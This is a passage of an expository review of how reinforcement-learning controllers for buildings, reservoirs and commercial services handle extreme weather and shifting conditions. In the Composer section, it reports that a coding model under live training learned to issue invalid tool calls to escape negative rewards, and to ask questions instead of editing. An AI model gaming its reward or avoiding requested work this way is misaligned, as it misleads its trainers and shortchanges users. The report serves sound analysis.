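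WGEN also limits how well the training can prepare a policy for drought. It generates each day as wet or dry with a probability that depends only on whether the previous day was wet, then draws the amount of rain, and then temperature and sunshine to match. If a dry day follows another dry day 80 per cent of the time, a dry spell has only about a 0.15 per cent chance of lasting at least 30 days. Real dry spells can last longer than this rule implies, because the same weather pattern may persist for weeks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a generator fitted to normal climate data does not capture the full range of extremes, and that policies trained on it may generalise poorly to climates where extremes are more frequent or severe.

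## Simulated buildings and reservoirs in extreme weather

An office recovers from a bad decision faster than a maize field does, often within a day, while a reservoir recovers more slowly and may still show the effects the following year. If fixed policies generally tolerate small changes in the weather and fail after large ones, simulations of both systems should show the same pattern. Few simulations include extreme weather, however. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, found very few studies that test controllers under the heatwaves projected for the coming decades.

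### An office in six kinds of weather

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, trained policies for a simulated single-storey building of 464 square metres in Arizona. Every hour, the policy receives 20 readings, including the weather, the indoor temperature, the number of occupants and the date. It then sets two temperatures, one below which the building heats and one above which it cools. The reward for the hour is

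R = −0.00005·P − 0.05·D,

where P is the electric power in watts and D is the percentage of occupants who would feel uncomfortable according to a standard formula. The second term counts only if people are in the building and D exceeds 20. At 5,000 watts, an hour with 19 per cent dissatisfied scores −0.25, and an hour with 21 per cent scores −1.30. The reward therefore contains a cliff, like the crop that wilts once the shortfall of water is too large. A policy that saves electricity by keeping D just under 20 could lose a lot on a slightly hotter day.

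The ordinary weather is a recorded year from Arizona plus random noise. To each recorded variable the program adds a quantity x, which changes every hour according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (μ − xₜ)/τ + σ√(2/τ)·Z,

where Z is a standard normal random number, σ sets the size of the noise, μ is the long-run average of x and τ determines how slowly x returns to it. Setting μ to 5 for temperature makes the year 5 °C warmer on average, with hotter and cooler spells. The researchers controlled the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine in this way. They tested each policy in ordinary weather and in five extreme settings: a hot, dry drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and erratic weather. Because a change in μ lasts for the whole simulated year, the "heatwave" resembles a hotter and damper climate more than it resembles one dangerous week.

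### Picking training weather by uncertainty

The simplest way to prepare a policy for unusual weather is to vary the training weather at random. Jang and colleagues drew each of the five averages independently and uniformly from a wide range, such as −31 to 61 °C for temperature. They also tried robust prioritised level replay, which generates weather the same way but trains mainly on the examples where the policy's predictions were most wrong.

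Their own method, ActivePLR, searches for weather in which the policy is uncertain. PPO, the algorithm they used, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return. ActivePLR switches off a random selection of the critic's nodes, records the prediction, and repeats this several times with different selections. If the predictions are all close to −50, the critic is fairly certain. If they range from −30 to −70, it probably has little experience of such weather. ActivePLR then adjusts the five weather averages φ in small steps to increase

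variance of the predictions − γ·(distance of φ from ordinary weather).

The second term and hard upper and lower limits keep the search from ending in weather that could never occur. The policy trains in the resulting weather for a simulated year, and the program stores that weather for later. As the store fills, ActivePLR repeats old examples more often, favouring those where the critic made large errors and those not used recently.

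Each policy trained for three million hourly steps, or about 340 simulated years, and the results are averages over five runs. Random variation did not significantly improve on ordinary training. In ordinary weather, the policy trained only on Arizona's weather did 8 per cent better than the policies trained by random variation or by replay. In the extreme settings, random variation did about as well as a simple rule-based thermostat schedule. Replay did better than both, but worse than ordinary training. Jang and colleagues suspect that the random weather was too unrealistic to be useful. Drawing weather variables independently can, for example, combine strong sunshine with extreme cold and saturated air.

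ActivePLR earned 9 per cent more than ordinary training in ordinary weather and 3 per cent more on average over all six settings. It also reduced the number of days with too many uncomfortable occupants by 15 per cent. In three of the five extreme settings it did significantly better than every rival except ActiveRL, its own variant without a store, which performed about equally well. Its average gain over the five extreme settings was less than 3 per cent, so it helped more in ordinary weather than in the extreme weather it was designed for. The ordinary policy evidently had a weakness unrelated to a changing climate. Similarly, in the Procgen games, training on a wider range of levels often improved scores on the training levels themselves.

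Jang and colleagues found that larger values of γ, which keep the training weather closer to normal, improved the policy's performance in both ordinary and extreme weather. They had expected a trade-off, with better performance in ordinary weather and worse performance in the extremes.

The researchers had designed the extreme settings by hand, so they also tested the policies on weather derived from 120 places across the United States. ActiveRL did better than ordinary training, random variation, replay and the rule-based schedule in all 120 places, with a median gain of 5 per cent over ordinary training. They modelled each place's weather as Arizona's plus an average offset and noise, which may not reproduce how the seasons differ between Arizona and, say, Alaska.

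In their last test, Jang and colleagues kept the same six kinds of weather but changed the simulator's time step. The policies had trained with one-hour steps and were now tested on the same building in 15-minute steps, with each action repeated four times. Returns fell by 8.5 per cent for ordinary training, about 7 per cent for random variation and replay, and 3.1 per cent for ActivePLR. The rule-based schedule lost little or nothing, so the finer simulation can't have made the task much harder, and retraining could probably recover most of the 8.5 per cent. They treat this test as a stand-in for moving from simulation to a real building, but the true gap is probably wider, because both versions share the same model of the walls, equipment and occupants.

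Changing the time step by an amount no occupant would notice reduced the ordinary policy's performance by more than ActivePLR improved on it across the six weather settings. The researchers did not train a separate policy for each extreme setting, so we can't tell from the results how much of the loss in extreme weather was recoverable and how much was unavoidable.

### Moving a policy to another climate

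Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, provide the missing yardstick for the same building, although with a different reward. They trained one policy in each of three climates and tested every policy in all three. Arizona is hot and dry, with an average temperature of 21.7 °C. New York is humid and averages 12.6 °C, and Washington State is cool and damp and averages 9.3 °C. The reward combines electricity use with the number of degrees by which the indoor temperature leaves a comfortable range. These are the average rewards per 15-minute step:

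| Tested in | Trained in Washington | Trained in New York | Trained in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | −0.226 | −0.251 | −0.258 |
| New York | −0.361 | −0.344 | −0.366 |
| Arizona | −0.482 | −0.460 | −0.454 |

When the Washington policy moves to Arizona, its reward falls by 0.256, which more than doubles its penalty. But the policy trained in Arizona earns only 0.028 more there than the Washington policy does. The same comparison for every possible move gives the following losses.

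| Move | Total loss | Unavoidable | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington to New York | 0.135 | 0.118 | 0.017 |
| Washington to Arizona | 0.256 | 0.228 | 0.028 |
| New York to Arizona | 0.116 | 0.110 | 0.006 |
| New York to Washington | −0.093 | −0.118 | 0.025 |
| Arizona to New York | −0.088 | −0.110 | 0.022 |
| Arizona to Washington | −0.196 | −0.228 | 0.032 |

When a policy trained in Washington is moved to Arizona, retraining would recover 11 per cent of the lost reward. Retraining would recover the most reward, 0.032, when a policy is moved from Arizona to Washington. That policy's reward improves by 0.196 after the move, but it still costs 14 per cent more in Washington than one trained there.

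Manjavacas and colleagues warn against comparing rewards across climates. A reward of −0.4 in a hot climate might represent control as good as −0.2 in a cool one, because the equipment uses less power for heating than for cooling. This may be partly because the building's heating coils burn gas, while the simulator reports electricity demand. The large "unavoidable" losses in the table therefore depend heavily on how the reward penalizes heating and cooling. The recoverable losses are more reliable, because each compares two policies in the same climate.

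The losses in the table are still estimates. All the training used the same random seed, so the small reported spreads cover only repeated tests of one policy and leave out differences between training runs. A gap of 0.006 could easily be due to chance in training. None of the learned policies did better than a rule-based thermostat schedule in this building, so the true recoverable losses are probably larger than those in the table. A policy trained on all three climates in succession did best in whichever climate came last, much like the maize policy that lost performance in ordinary weather after training on extremes.

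In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) transferred policies between five cities. Their simulator models the street as well as the building, so waste heat from air conditioning warms the air outside. A policy trained in Beijing did slightly worse than the local policies in London and New York, and about as well or better in Hong Kong and Singapore. They then ranked the policies in each city and added up the ranks. The New York policy came first, followed by those from Beijing, Hong Kong, London and Singapore.

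They suggest that policies trained where temperatures vary more tend to transfer better. Singapore fits this explanation because it is hot all year, so a policy trained there never encounters cold weather and has to extrapolate. However, five cities are too few to establish the rule, and adding up ranks discards the size of the differences. The Singapore and London policies had almost identical average rewards in their own cities in the training simulator, −7.66 and −7.65, so performance there did not predict how well they would transfer.

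The comparison with the simulator's default settings, which nearly all the transferred policies beat, is less informative. By default, the air conditioning in New York, Beijing and Hong Kong starts only when the indoor temperature reaches about 37 °C. In London and Singapore the threshold is 107 °C, so the air conditioning never starts. The large gain from reinforcement learning in Singapore is therefore measured against a building without cooling.

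Percentages of raw rewards would also mislead here. In the formula printed by Yu and colleagues, the comfort penalty is the sum of the indoor temperature's distances from 18 °C and from 24 °C. That sum is 6 anywhere between the two, so with a weight of 0.9 every policy loses at least 5.4 per step, even in perfect comfort. The London policy's reward of −7.65 therefore includes only 2.25 of penalty that a policy could influence, and a second policy that scored 10 per cent worse would have increased that part by about a third.

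The recoverable losses may be modest partly because a wall conducts heat the same way in every season. *ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictive model of a seven-zone office on winter data, guided by a heat-balance equation, and used it in summer. The model's error for room temperature was 6.8 per cent of the average, compared with 34 and 38 per cent for two purely statistical models. The paper reports that a controller using the guided model lost little performance between seasons, or between Stockholm and Arizona. A policy that has learned how a building stores and loses heat can apply much of that knowledge in a new climate.

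### When the building itself changes

The losses can be much larger when the building responds differently to the same weather. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, changed the properties of a simulated heated zone, including its walls, its heat pump and the low-level controller that runs the pump. They compared four controllers in the altered zone. One had an exact model of the zone and planned ahead with it, which made it close to optimal. Taking its cost as 100, the costs implied by their percentages are:

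| Controller | Cost in the altered zone |
|---|---|
| Planner with an exact model | 100 |
| Policy trained on many random zones | 147 |
| Policy trained on the original zone only | 302 |
| Constant thermostat setting | 367 |

In the altered zone, the policy trained on the original zone cost three times as much as the planner, so about two thirds of its cost was avoidable in principle. In the original zone, it had cost slightly less than the policy trained on many zones. Boitel and Zhang report this comparison for only one altered zone, and other alterations may do less harm. In the cross-climate tests, by contrast, the Washington policy cost only 6 per cent more in Arizona than the policy trained there.

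In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a policy trained on a building in good condition still kept the rooms comfortable after the building had deteriorated, but it used more energy in every such case. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a draughty house needs more heat under any controller.

### Release rules that memorise the record

Reservoir operators want to store water for dry months while leaving enough empty space to catch a flood.

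Engineers often design their release rules by policy search, a close relative of reinforcement learning. They write a rule with adjustable numbers θ, such as the storage level above which the dam releases extra water. A computer simulates the rule on a set of inflow sequences S, scores each complete run, changes the numbers and tries again, in search of

θ* = argmax (1/n) Σ J(θ, s), summed over the n sequences s in S.

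Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise the same kind of average but also learn from the rewards within each run. Policy search needs only the final score, so it works well for short rules that an operator can read and check.

The search can also overfit. A 35-year record has a 70 per cent chance of containing no once-in-a-hundred-years flood. If it does contain one, the search may fit its rule to that flood's exact timing. Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy Search*, tested two remedies at Folsom Reservoir in California. Their rules were decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to choose how much water to release.

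The first remedy, bootstrap aggregation or bagging, reshuffles the historical record into many alternative histories. The computer finds a policy for each history and combines the policies' decisions. Quirks that suit one sequence of floods and droughts tend to cancel out, while responses that work in most sequences remain. The second remedy, cross-validation, selects policies by their performance on data that the search has not used.

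The study's data repository contains 30 trees trained on the flows of 1982 to 2016 and 30 trained on reshuffled versions of those flows. Brodeur and colleagues tested the policies on reshuffled flows from 1923 to 1981, using a reconstruction of annual flows since the year 900 to guide the reshuffling. Selecting policies on data not used to train them improved both water supply and flood control on the test flows when combined with some methods of pooling policies, and it required no additional computing. These gains came without retraining for a new climate. Like the maize policy trained on a single year, the original release rules had been trained on too few examples of the climate they were in.

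Reshuffling the historical record cannot produce a climate that the record does not contain, so engineers use synthetic floods or climate projections. In a study of Coralville Reservoir in Iowa, a reinforcement-learning policy learned to control the dam's gates from artificially varied inflows and was then tested on the 2013 flood, which differed from its training data. The policy transferred well, and fine-tuning made it almost as good as the best policy for that flood. The gain from fine-tuning depended on hindsight, as did the gains of the retrained maize policies.

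### Which futures to train on

Climate projections disagree widely. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) used 97 projections for northern California in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*. Across these projections, average river flow at the end of the century ranges from about half to about one and a half times its historical level. They simulated three large reservoirs, Shasta, Oroville and Folsom, to find out which projections make the best training set.

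Their policies adjust 34 numbers in the existing operating rules. These set how pessimistic the inflow forecasts are, how far operators may cut releases in different types of year, and how early each reservoir may begin to refill after the flood season. The search optimizes for flood control, water left in storage at the end of the year, flow through the river delta, water deliveries and hydropower. No policy is best on all five, so the search returns a set of compromises.

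For each projection, the researchers also calculated a baseline regret, the room for improvement over the present rules. They used the search to optimise a set of policies for that projection alone, with perfect foresight, and measured how far the set's performance extends beyond that of the present rules. With two objectives, this measure is an area. Suppose the present rules score 0 on both, one new policy gains 0.4 on supply and 0.5 on flood control, and another gains 0.6 and 0.2. Each policy's gains form the sides of a rectangle. The rectangles have areas of 0.20 and 0.12 and overlap by 0.08, so the baseline regret is 0.24. With five objectives, the measure is a five-dimensional volume.

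Baseline regret is thus a version of the recoverable loss, measured for today's rules. Perfect foresight inflates it, just as training on the tested season inflated the value of retraining in Iowa. Cohen and colleagues grouped the projections for 2070 to 2100 by river flow, snowpack and baseline regret. A wet group and a dry group both had low regret. The third group had high regret and included both wet and dry futures, so the total amount of water did not determine how much a better policy could gain.

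They trained policies on about half of each group and tested them on the other half:

| Training set | Projections | Result over all 47 test projections |
|---|---|---|
| High regret | 13 | Better than any set with only low-regret projections |
| Low regret, wet and dry | 37 | Worse than the high-regret set |
| All groups | 50 | No significant difference from the high-regret set |

Policies trained on the 13 high-regret projections therefore did better than those trained on the other 37, which covered a similar range of wet and dry conditions. They also did about as well as policies trained on all 50, and took 9,733 hours of computing, including calculating the regrets, instead of 24,500. The best training set for low-regret wet futures combined the high-regret projections with wet ones, and the best set for low-regret dry futures combined them with dry ones. Adding low-regret dry projections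 made policies worse in wet futures, so a larger training set can reduce performance, as random weather did in the Arizona building.

Cohen and colleagues think the high-regret futures probably helped because they vary more from year to year and contain a wider range of extreme events, though they acknowledge that other properties, such as the timing of flows, may have contributed. The scoring was generous because, before comparing the training sets, they discarded every policy that failed to beat the present rules in all the test projections, which no operator could do in advance.

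*InFlow* (2026), a study of seasonal energy storage, compared cautious and ordinary policies over 9,000 simulated years. When the dry season followed the model, the cautious policies cost slightly more on average but much less in the worst years. When the dry season was worse than modelled, they no longer cost more on average and still cost less in the worst years.

### Recoverable losses and thresholds

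In the most severe Iowa drought, a better policy could recover about a third of the loss for maize, a larger share than for an office policy moved from Washington to Arizona. The reservoir studies do not give a comparable share, because they measure how far present rules fall short in each future without isolating the loss due to the change in climate. Some of that shortfall probably exists already, because the present rules were never optimal. A study of Texas reservoirs under projected climates found that current rules would continue to reduce flood risk, but that evaporation and sediment build-up made revisions urgent. Sediment accumulates slowly and has little to do with any single drought or flood, so an operator who waits for an extreme event before revising the rules may wait too long.

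The cross-climate tests show little sign of a threshold. On average, New York is 3.3 °C warmer than Washington, and Arizona is 12.4 °C warmer than Washington. For the policy trained in Washington, the recoverable loss was only 1.6 times as large in Arizona as in New York. It would have been about 14 times as large if it grew with the square of the temperature difference. For the policy trained in New York, the recoverable loss was smaller in Arizona than in Washington, even though the temperature change was nearly three times as large. Average temperature is a crude measure of climate, and three climates with one training run each could not reveal a sharp threshold. To find one, researchers would have to warm the same building in small steps and train several new policies at each step.

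In very severe conditions, the recoverable loss might even shrink. A new policy can't get more cooling from air conditioning that already runs at full power all day, or release water from an empty reservoir. A better policy would have to act earlier, for example by cooling the building overnight before a hot day. Cohen and colleagues' reservoir policies also acted earlier. Because snow melts earlier in a warmer climate, less water arrives in summer, so the policies began refilling the reservoirs sooner and held back some releases in spring. In the simulations, this left more water in storage in May and June than the present rules did.

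## Records from deployed systems

Outside a simulator, a company that uses reinforcement learning experiences each extreme event only once, usually with one policy running, and chooses what to publish about it. Companies have published very little about extreme events, and the accounts from Loon, Cursor, Lyft and Amazon do not compare a fixed policy with a retrained one during such an event. They are more useful for judging whether a policy should keep learning in ordinary use.

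### A fixed policy in the stratosphere

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons cannot steer sideways, so a controller moves them up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Loon trained a controller in simulation and, according to Behdin and colleagues, did not change it during flight. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the controller outperformed the company's earlier algorithm. On flights lasting days or weeks, it kept balloons within 50 km of their target about 55 per cent of the time. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as practical for a whole fleet.

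Stratospheric winds vary a great deal, but the developers had prepared the controller for this by artificially varying its training data. Its success, like that of robots trained in randomised simulators, shows that a fixed policy can handle variation it has trained for. It is weaker evidence that such a policy could handle a lasting change in the winds. Because Loon compared the controller with an older algorithm, the experiment did not measure how much retraining would have improved performance.

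### The argument for learning without end

Behdin and colleagues argue against fixed policies using the idea of a continual learning problem, which they define as one where the best agents never stop learning. Their argument covers agents that lack the capacity, data or computing power to reach an optimal policy but still receive a reliable reward after deployment. For example, a ride-sharing company can count completed trips, and a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers accept.

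They list four sources of change after deployment:

- The agent's own actions alter its environment, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations.
- The people in charge change the goal, and with it the reward.
- Situations arise that training did not include.

The second and third correspond to shifts in the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism, and the fourth is the problem of extrapolation. The first is not necessarily a distribution shift, because users' tastes may respond to recommendations in a fixed way that a policy could in principle learn before deployment. Further learning helps if the initial training missed part of this response, which is likely when the environment consists of millions of people.

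Behdin and colleagues compared an agent that kept learning with frozen copies of its policy, a comparison that most deployments lack. The agent had to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there, with and without simulated rust that made the joint harder to turn. It learned for 250,000 steps, and the researchers copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. When the joint did not rust, the later copies did as well as the learning agent. When it did rust, they fell behind because they had not learned to apply enough force. The learning agent remained close to optimal, so most of the copies' loss was recoverable. The researchers saw the same trend in 30 runs, though they note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

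Continual learning suits rust because rust builds up gradually and the agent receives an informative reward at every step. By contrast, an agent that learned only from real maize harvests would have just one result from a drought year by the time the drought ended.

Behdin and colleagues accept that some policies can stay fixed. Their example is a checkers program that further learning could not improve because its developers had solved the game. They also count an agent as having stopped learning if its policy stays within a small distance of a fixed one, since a deployed system may have an acceptable range of performance. Constant updates may recover too little performance to justify their cost and risk, as might be true for the simulated office policy that moved from Washington to Arizona.

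### Cursor Tab

One of their two main commercial examples is Cursor Tab, a feature of a code editor that predicts a programmer's next change. The figures come from the company. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They illustrate its training with a simple reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

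0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. The gradient calculation is valid only for data from the current version of the policy, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which roughly 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

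The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the share that users accepted was 28 per cent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted almost as many suggestions as before, and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that users didn't accept.

This is good evidence that real users' responses can improve a policy, but weaker evidence that the policy must keep learning, because Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor rather than with a frozen copy of the new model. The gain might have lasted for months even if the company had stopped training on the day it took these measurements. Behdin and colleagues attribute the rapid updates to the training method's need for fresh data, so the pace does not imply that programming changes every two hours.

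The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub, which makes a rival assistant, explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters programmers keep.

### Lyft's driver matching

Every few seconds, the ride-sharing company Lyft gathers the waiting requests and available drivers in an area, gives each possible pair a weight, and chooses the set of matches with the highest total weight. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company began to learn these weights while the system was running.

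The program estimates V(s), the amount that an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. When a driver takes a trip with fare r and duration d to a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)].

Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is $225. A driver there gets a $45 ride to a place where the discounted value of future earnings is $200. The total is $245, which is $20 more than the estimate, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to $227. When drivers wait without a passenger, they earn nothing and the estimate falls. The weight of a match is the term in square brackets, adjusted for the chance of a cancellation. Lyft therefore retrains its policy in small steps all day.

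Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values from historical data and left them unchanged for a period such as a week. In Miami, Lyft's estimates rose above those of the previous week on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels in the last two days of the week. A system with weekly updates could have missed most of this change. Azagirre and colleagues show that the estimates moved in the right direction, but they do not show how much worse the matches would have been with the previous week's values.

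Lyft tested the new algorithm for a month in 2021 by switching it on and off for everyone in a region at once. It could not assign the algorithm to only half of its passengers, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. It assigned periods at random, paired each on period with an off period, and reversed the assignments the following week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours, and the company discarded the data around the switches.

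While the new algorithm was on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver was 13 per cent lower. Passengers cancelled 3 per cent fewer requests and gave 1 per cent more five-star ratings. Lyft used internal models to estimate that the algorithm added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

During the "off" periods, Lyft used its older matching algorithm, which did not use the learned values. The test therefore measured the combined benefit of taking drivers' future earnings into account and keeping the estimates up to date. Testing a third version with the previous week's values would have separated the two effects. If that version had performed almost as well as the new algorithm, weekly retraining would have been enough. The market was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, so the gain could be larger or smaller in an ordinary year.

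### Problems that continued learning can cause

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, and released new versions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two faults that this training produced. In one, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid tool calls (commands to read files or run programs) on tasks it was likely to fail, because training originally discarded examples that contained them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

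The second fault was harder to recognise. The reward did not penalise the model for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but under this reward the model would have edited less and less. Staff noticed the trend while monitoring the system and changed the reward.

Both faults could appear without any change in the programmers' needs. Learning from live use caused the decline, and a fixed model would not have developed such new habits after its release. Cursor runs automated tests on each version before release, but these cover only problems somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also exposes faults like these, because real users complain about them, whereas on a simulated benchmark they would only raise the score. The live training helped overall. In comparisons with users, Composer's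 edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

Lyft found that a policy that keeps changing complicates other people's work. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on the project, gives the example of a team testing new prices. If the matching algorithm changes during the test, the team cannot easily tell which change caused the result. Martin also worries that engineers will find the algorithm harder to improve if they no longer understand what it is doing.

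Partly for this reason, Lyft did not use a deep neural network to estimate drivers' earnings. Azagirre and colleagues considered such networks too opaque for a critical system that learns in real time, so they used a weighted sum of factors such as location and time of day. The system still needed human maintenance, even though it learned continually. An early version made a significant number of poor matches because its designers had left out some complications of the real market, and they expect to have to revise the algorithm as the service evolves.

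Some systems can't be allowed to learn from real mistakes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) concerns 14 gates that regulate water between the sea and a fjord on the west coast of Denmark. It rules out trial and error on the real gates because bad decisions would have real consequences. Instead, the controller's strategy is to come from a digital twin, a simulation of the water levels on both sides of the gates, with periodic updates during operation to account for new weather forecasts and the rising sea. The quality of the strategy is therefore limited by the quality of the simulation.

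Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not safe either, because they deteriorate as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learning agent behaves unexpectedly. They count periodic retraining as a form of continual learning, but their main objection to it is that people usually decide when it happens, which limits the agent to what those people know. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a code editor, where a bad update annoys users. Operators of sea gates would probably want to keep the decision, even if a network could train indefinitely without losing its ability to learn.

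### The pandemic as a test

Lyft's reinforcement-learning system for matching riders with drivers never faced the initial collapse in demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it reached all of the company's markets only in late 2021. The pandemic abruptly changed conditions for many commercial systems. At Lyft, demand for rides fell sharply in early 2020, while many drivers stayed on for the first few weeks. Demand then recovered slowly and unevenly, and the supply of drivers did not always keep pace. According to Kellogg Insight, the company tried to adjust its existing matching algorithm, which did not use reinforcement learning, and found this much harder than expected. It developed the learned system in response.

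In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues trained a policy at Amazon to decide how much of each product to order. They tested it on historical data (a backtest) and in live use. The backtest used weekly records of 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019, with the first 104 weeks for training and the last 19 for testing. It therefore excludes the pandemic, when retailers faced abrupt changes in both demand and supply.

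The backtest relies on the assumption that Amazon's orders do not affect customers' demand, competitors' prices or suppliers' delivery times. If this holds, researchers can replay the same history under any ordering policy. The records do not include demand from customers who found a product out of stock, so the researchers estimated it from the number of people who viewed the product's page. The returns below are percentages of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. All policies started with the stock left by the standard rule.

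| Ordering policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Standard rule (order up to a target stock) | 65 |
| Standard rule, adjusted for delivery times | 74 |
| Best learned policy | 79 |

As with the expert fertiliser schedule in Iowa, a simple rule came fairly close to the learned policy. No real policy could recover all of the remaining 21 points, because future demand can't be known in advance.

In the live trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly divided 10,000 products between the learned policy and the existing production system for 26 weeks. The learned policy held about 12 per cent less stock (plus or minus 6 points), and revenue did not change detectably. They do not give the dates, so the trial can't serve as evidence about the pandemic.

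Their simulator also assumed that suppliers deliver everything Amazon orders. They warn that when suppliers fall short, a policy that always buys more may do better because it has spare stock. The live policy's main achievement was to hold less stock, which saves money in normal times but could be costly during a shortage. A backtest that assumes perfect deliveries would not show this problem.

A similar backtest could still provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could replay 2020, with its actual delays and shortages, and compare a frozen policy trained on data up to the end of 2019 with one retrained every month. This would show how much of the lost performance retraining recovered after a real disruption, without exposing any customer to a bad policy.

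*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a larger deployment, of the inventory system *DeepStock* (2026) at Alibaba's online marketplace Tmall. The survey says that earlier evidence on inventory was limited to benchmarks, but this overlooks Amazon's live trial. DeepStock steers the learned policy towards the classical practice of ordering up to a target stock, which speeds up training and makes the orders easier to interpret. This might also prevent absurd orders in unfamiliar conditions, although a target based on last year's sales can be badly wrong after demand collapses.

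The most direct claim about the pandemic comes from finance. In 2020 the Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden, a system that decides how many shares to buy at each step of a large order, according to RBC Borealis, the bank's research arm. An RBC executive told Markets Media that the volatility during COVID-19 had been "a great proving ground" for Aiden. The Trade's *Traders at RBC Capital Markets develop AI-based electronic trading platform* repeated the claim that Aiden recognised the sudden changes in the market. A guide from the Global Risk Institute later stated that "RL-based solutions" had reportedly recognised those changes, adapted and preserved performance for clients. The wording is so similar that this more general claim may well come from one bank's launch statement.

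Even if Aiden maintained its performance, it may have done so only by reacting to current prices and trading volumes, which a fixed policy can also do. To show that learning during the crisis helped, RBC would have had to compare Aiden with a fixed copy from before the pandemic on similar orders.

Companies have little reason to run such a copy, since they expect it to perform worse. They also have little reason to publish failures, and a project that fails in its first crisis may never produce a paper. The published cases therefore probably overstate how well deployed policies perform when their environment changes, whether the policies are fixed or still learning.

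Manual takeovers during a crisis can distort the records too. If staff switch a dam or a building to manual control during a flood or heatwave, the log of the worst days shows how well the staff performed, and the policy's average covers only the easier days. Operators could reduce this problem by recording each takeover along with the action the policy would have chosen. With a good simulator, researchers could then estimate what would have happened if the policy had stayed in control.

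## Trials of training for many conditions

Loon could leave its balloon controller unchanged in flight because the developers had varied the winds during training. In this kind of robust training, developers can train for the best return in the worst condition they think possible, or draw conditions at random and train for the best average return. Either way, they have to decide in advance which conditions to include.

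### Planning for the worst case

Iyengar (2005) and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) developed the theory of the robust MDP. An ordinary MDP has one set of transition dynamics, whereas a robust MDP has a set U of candidates. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest guaranteed return,

max over π of [min over p in U of J(π, p)].

An earlier version of the first paper, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), proves that a planner can solve this problem one step at a time. With discounting, the robust Bellman equation is

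V(s) = max over a of [min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)(r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))],

where V(s) is the best guaranteed return from state s and U(s, a) contains the candidate probabilities for the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. Calculating the right-hand side once is called a backup, because it carries the values of later states back to an earlier one.

Suppose a farmer can hire an irrigation pump each spring for 50. A very dry summer leaves the farm with an income of 100 if it has no pump. Otherwise the farm earns 600, less any hire charge. U contains the usual climate, in which one summer in twenty is very dry, and a drier climate, in which one in five is. Without discounting, the expected incomes are:

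| Choice | Usual climate | Drier climate | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 575 | 500 | 500 |
| Pump | 550 | 550 | 550 |

In the usual climate, spring is worth 575 without the pump and 550 with it, so a planner that considers only that climate does not hire the pump. The robust backup uses the drier climate's value of 500 for going without the pump, so it favours hiring and gives spring a value of 550. Hiring the pump costs the farmer 25 a year if the climate has not changed and gains 50 a year if it has, so it pays on average when the probability of the drier climate exceeds one third. In the first section's example, the farmer raised that probability to 31 per cent after one very dry summer and 64 per cent after two, and so should hire the pump only after the second.

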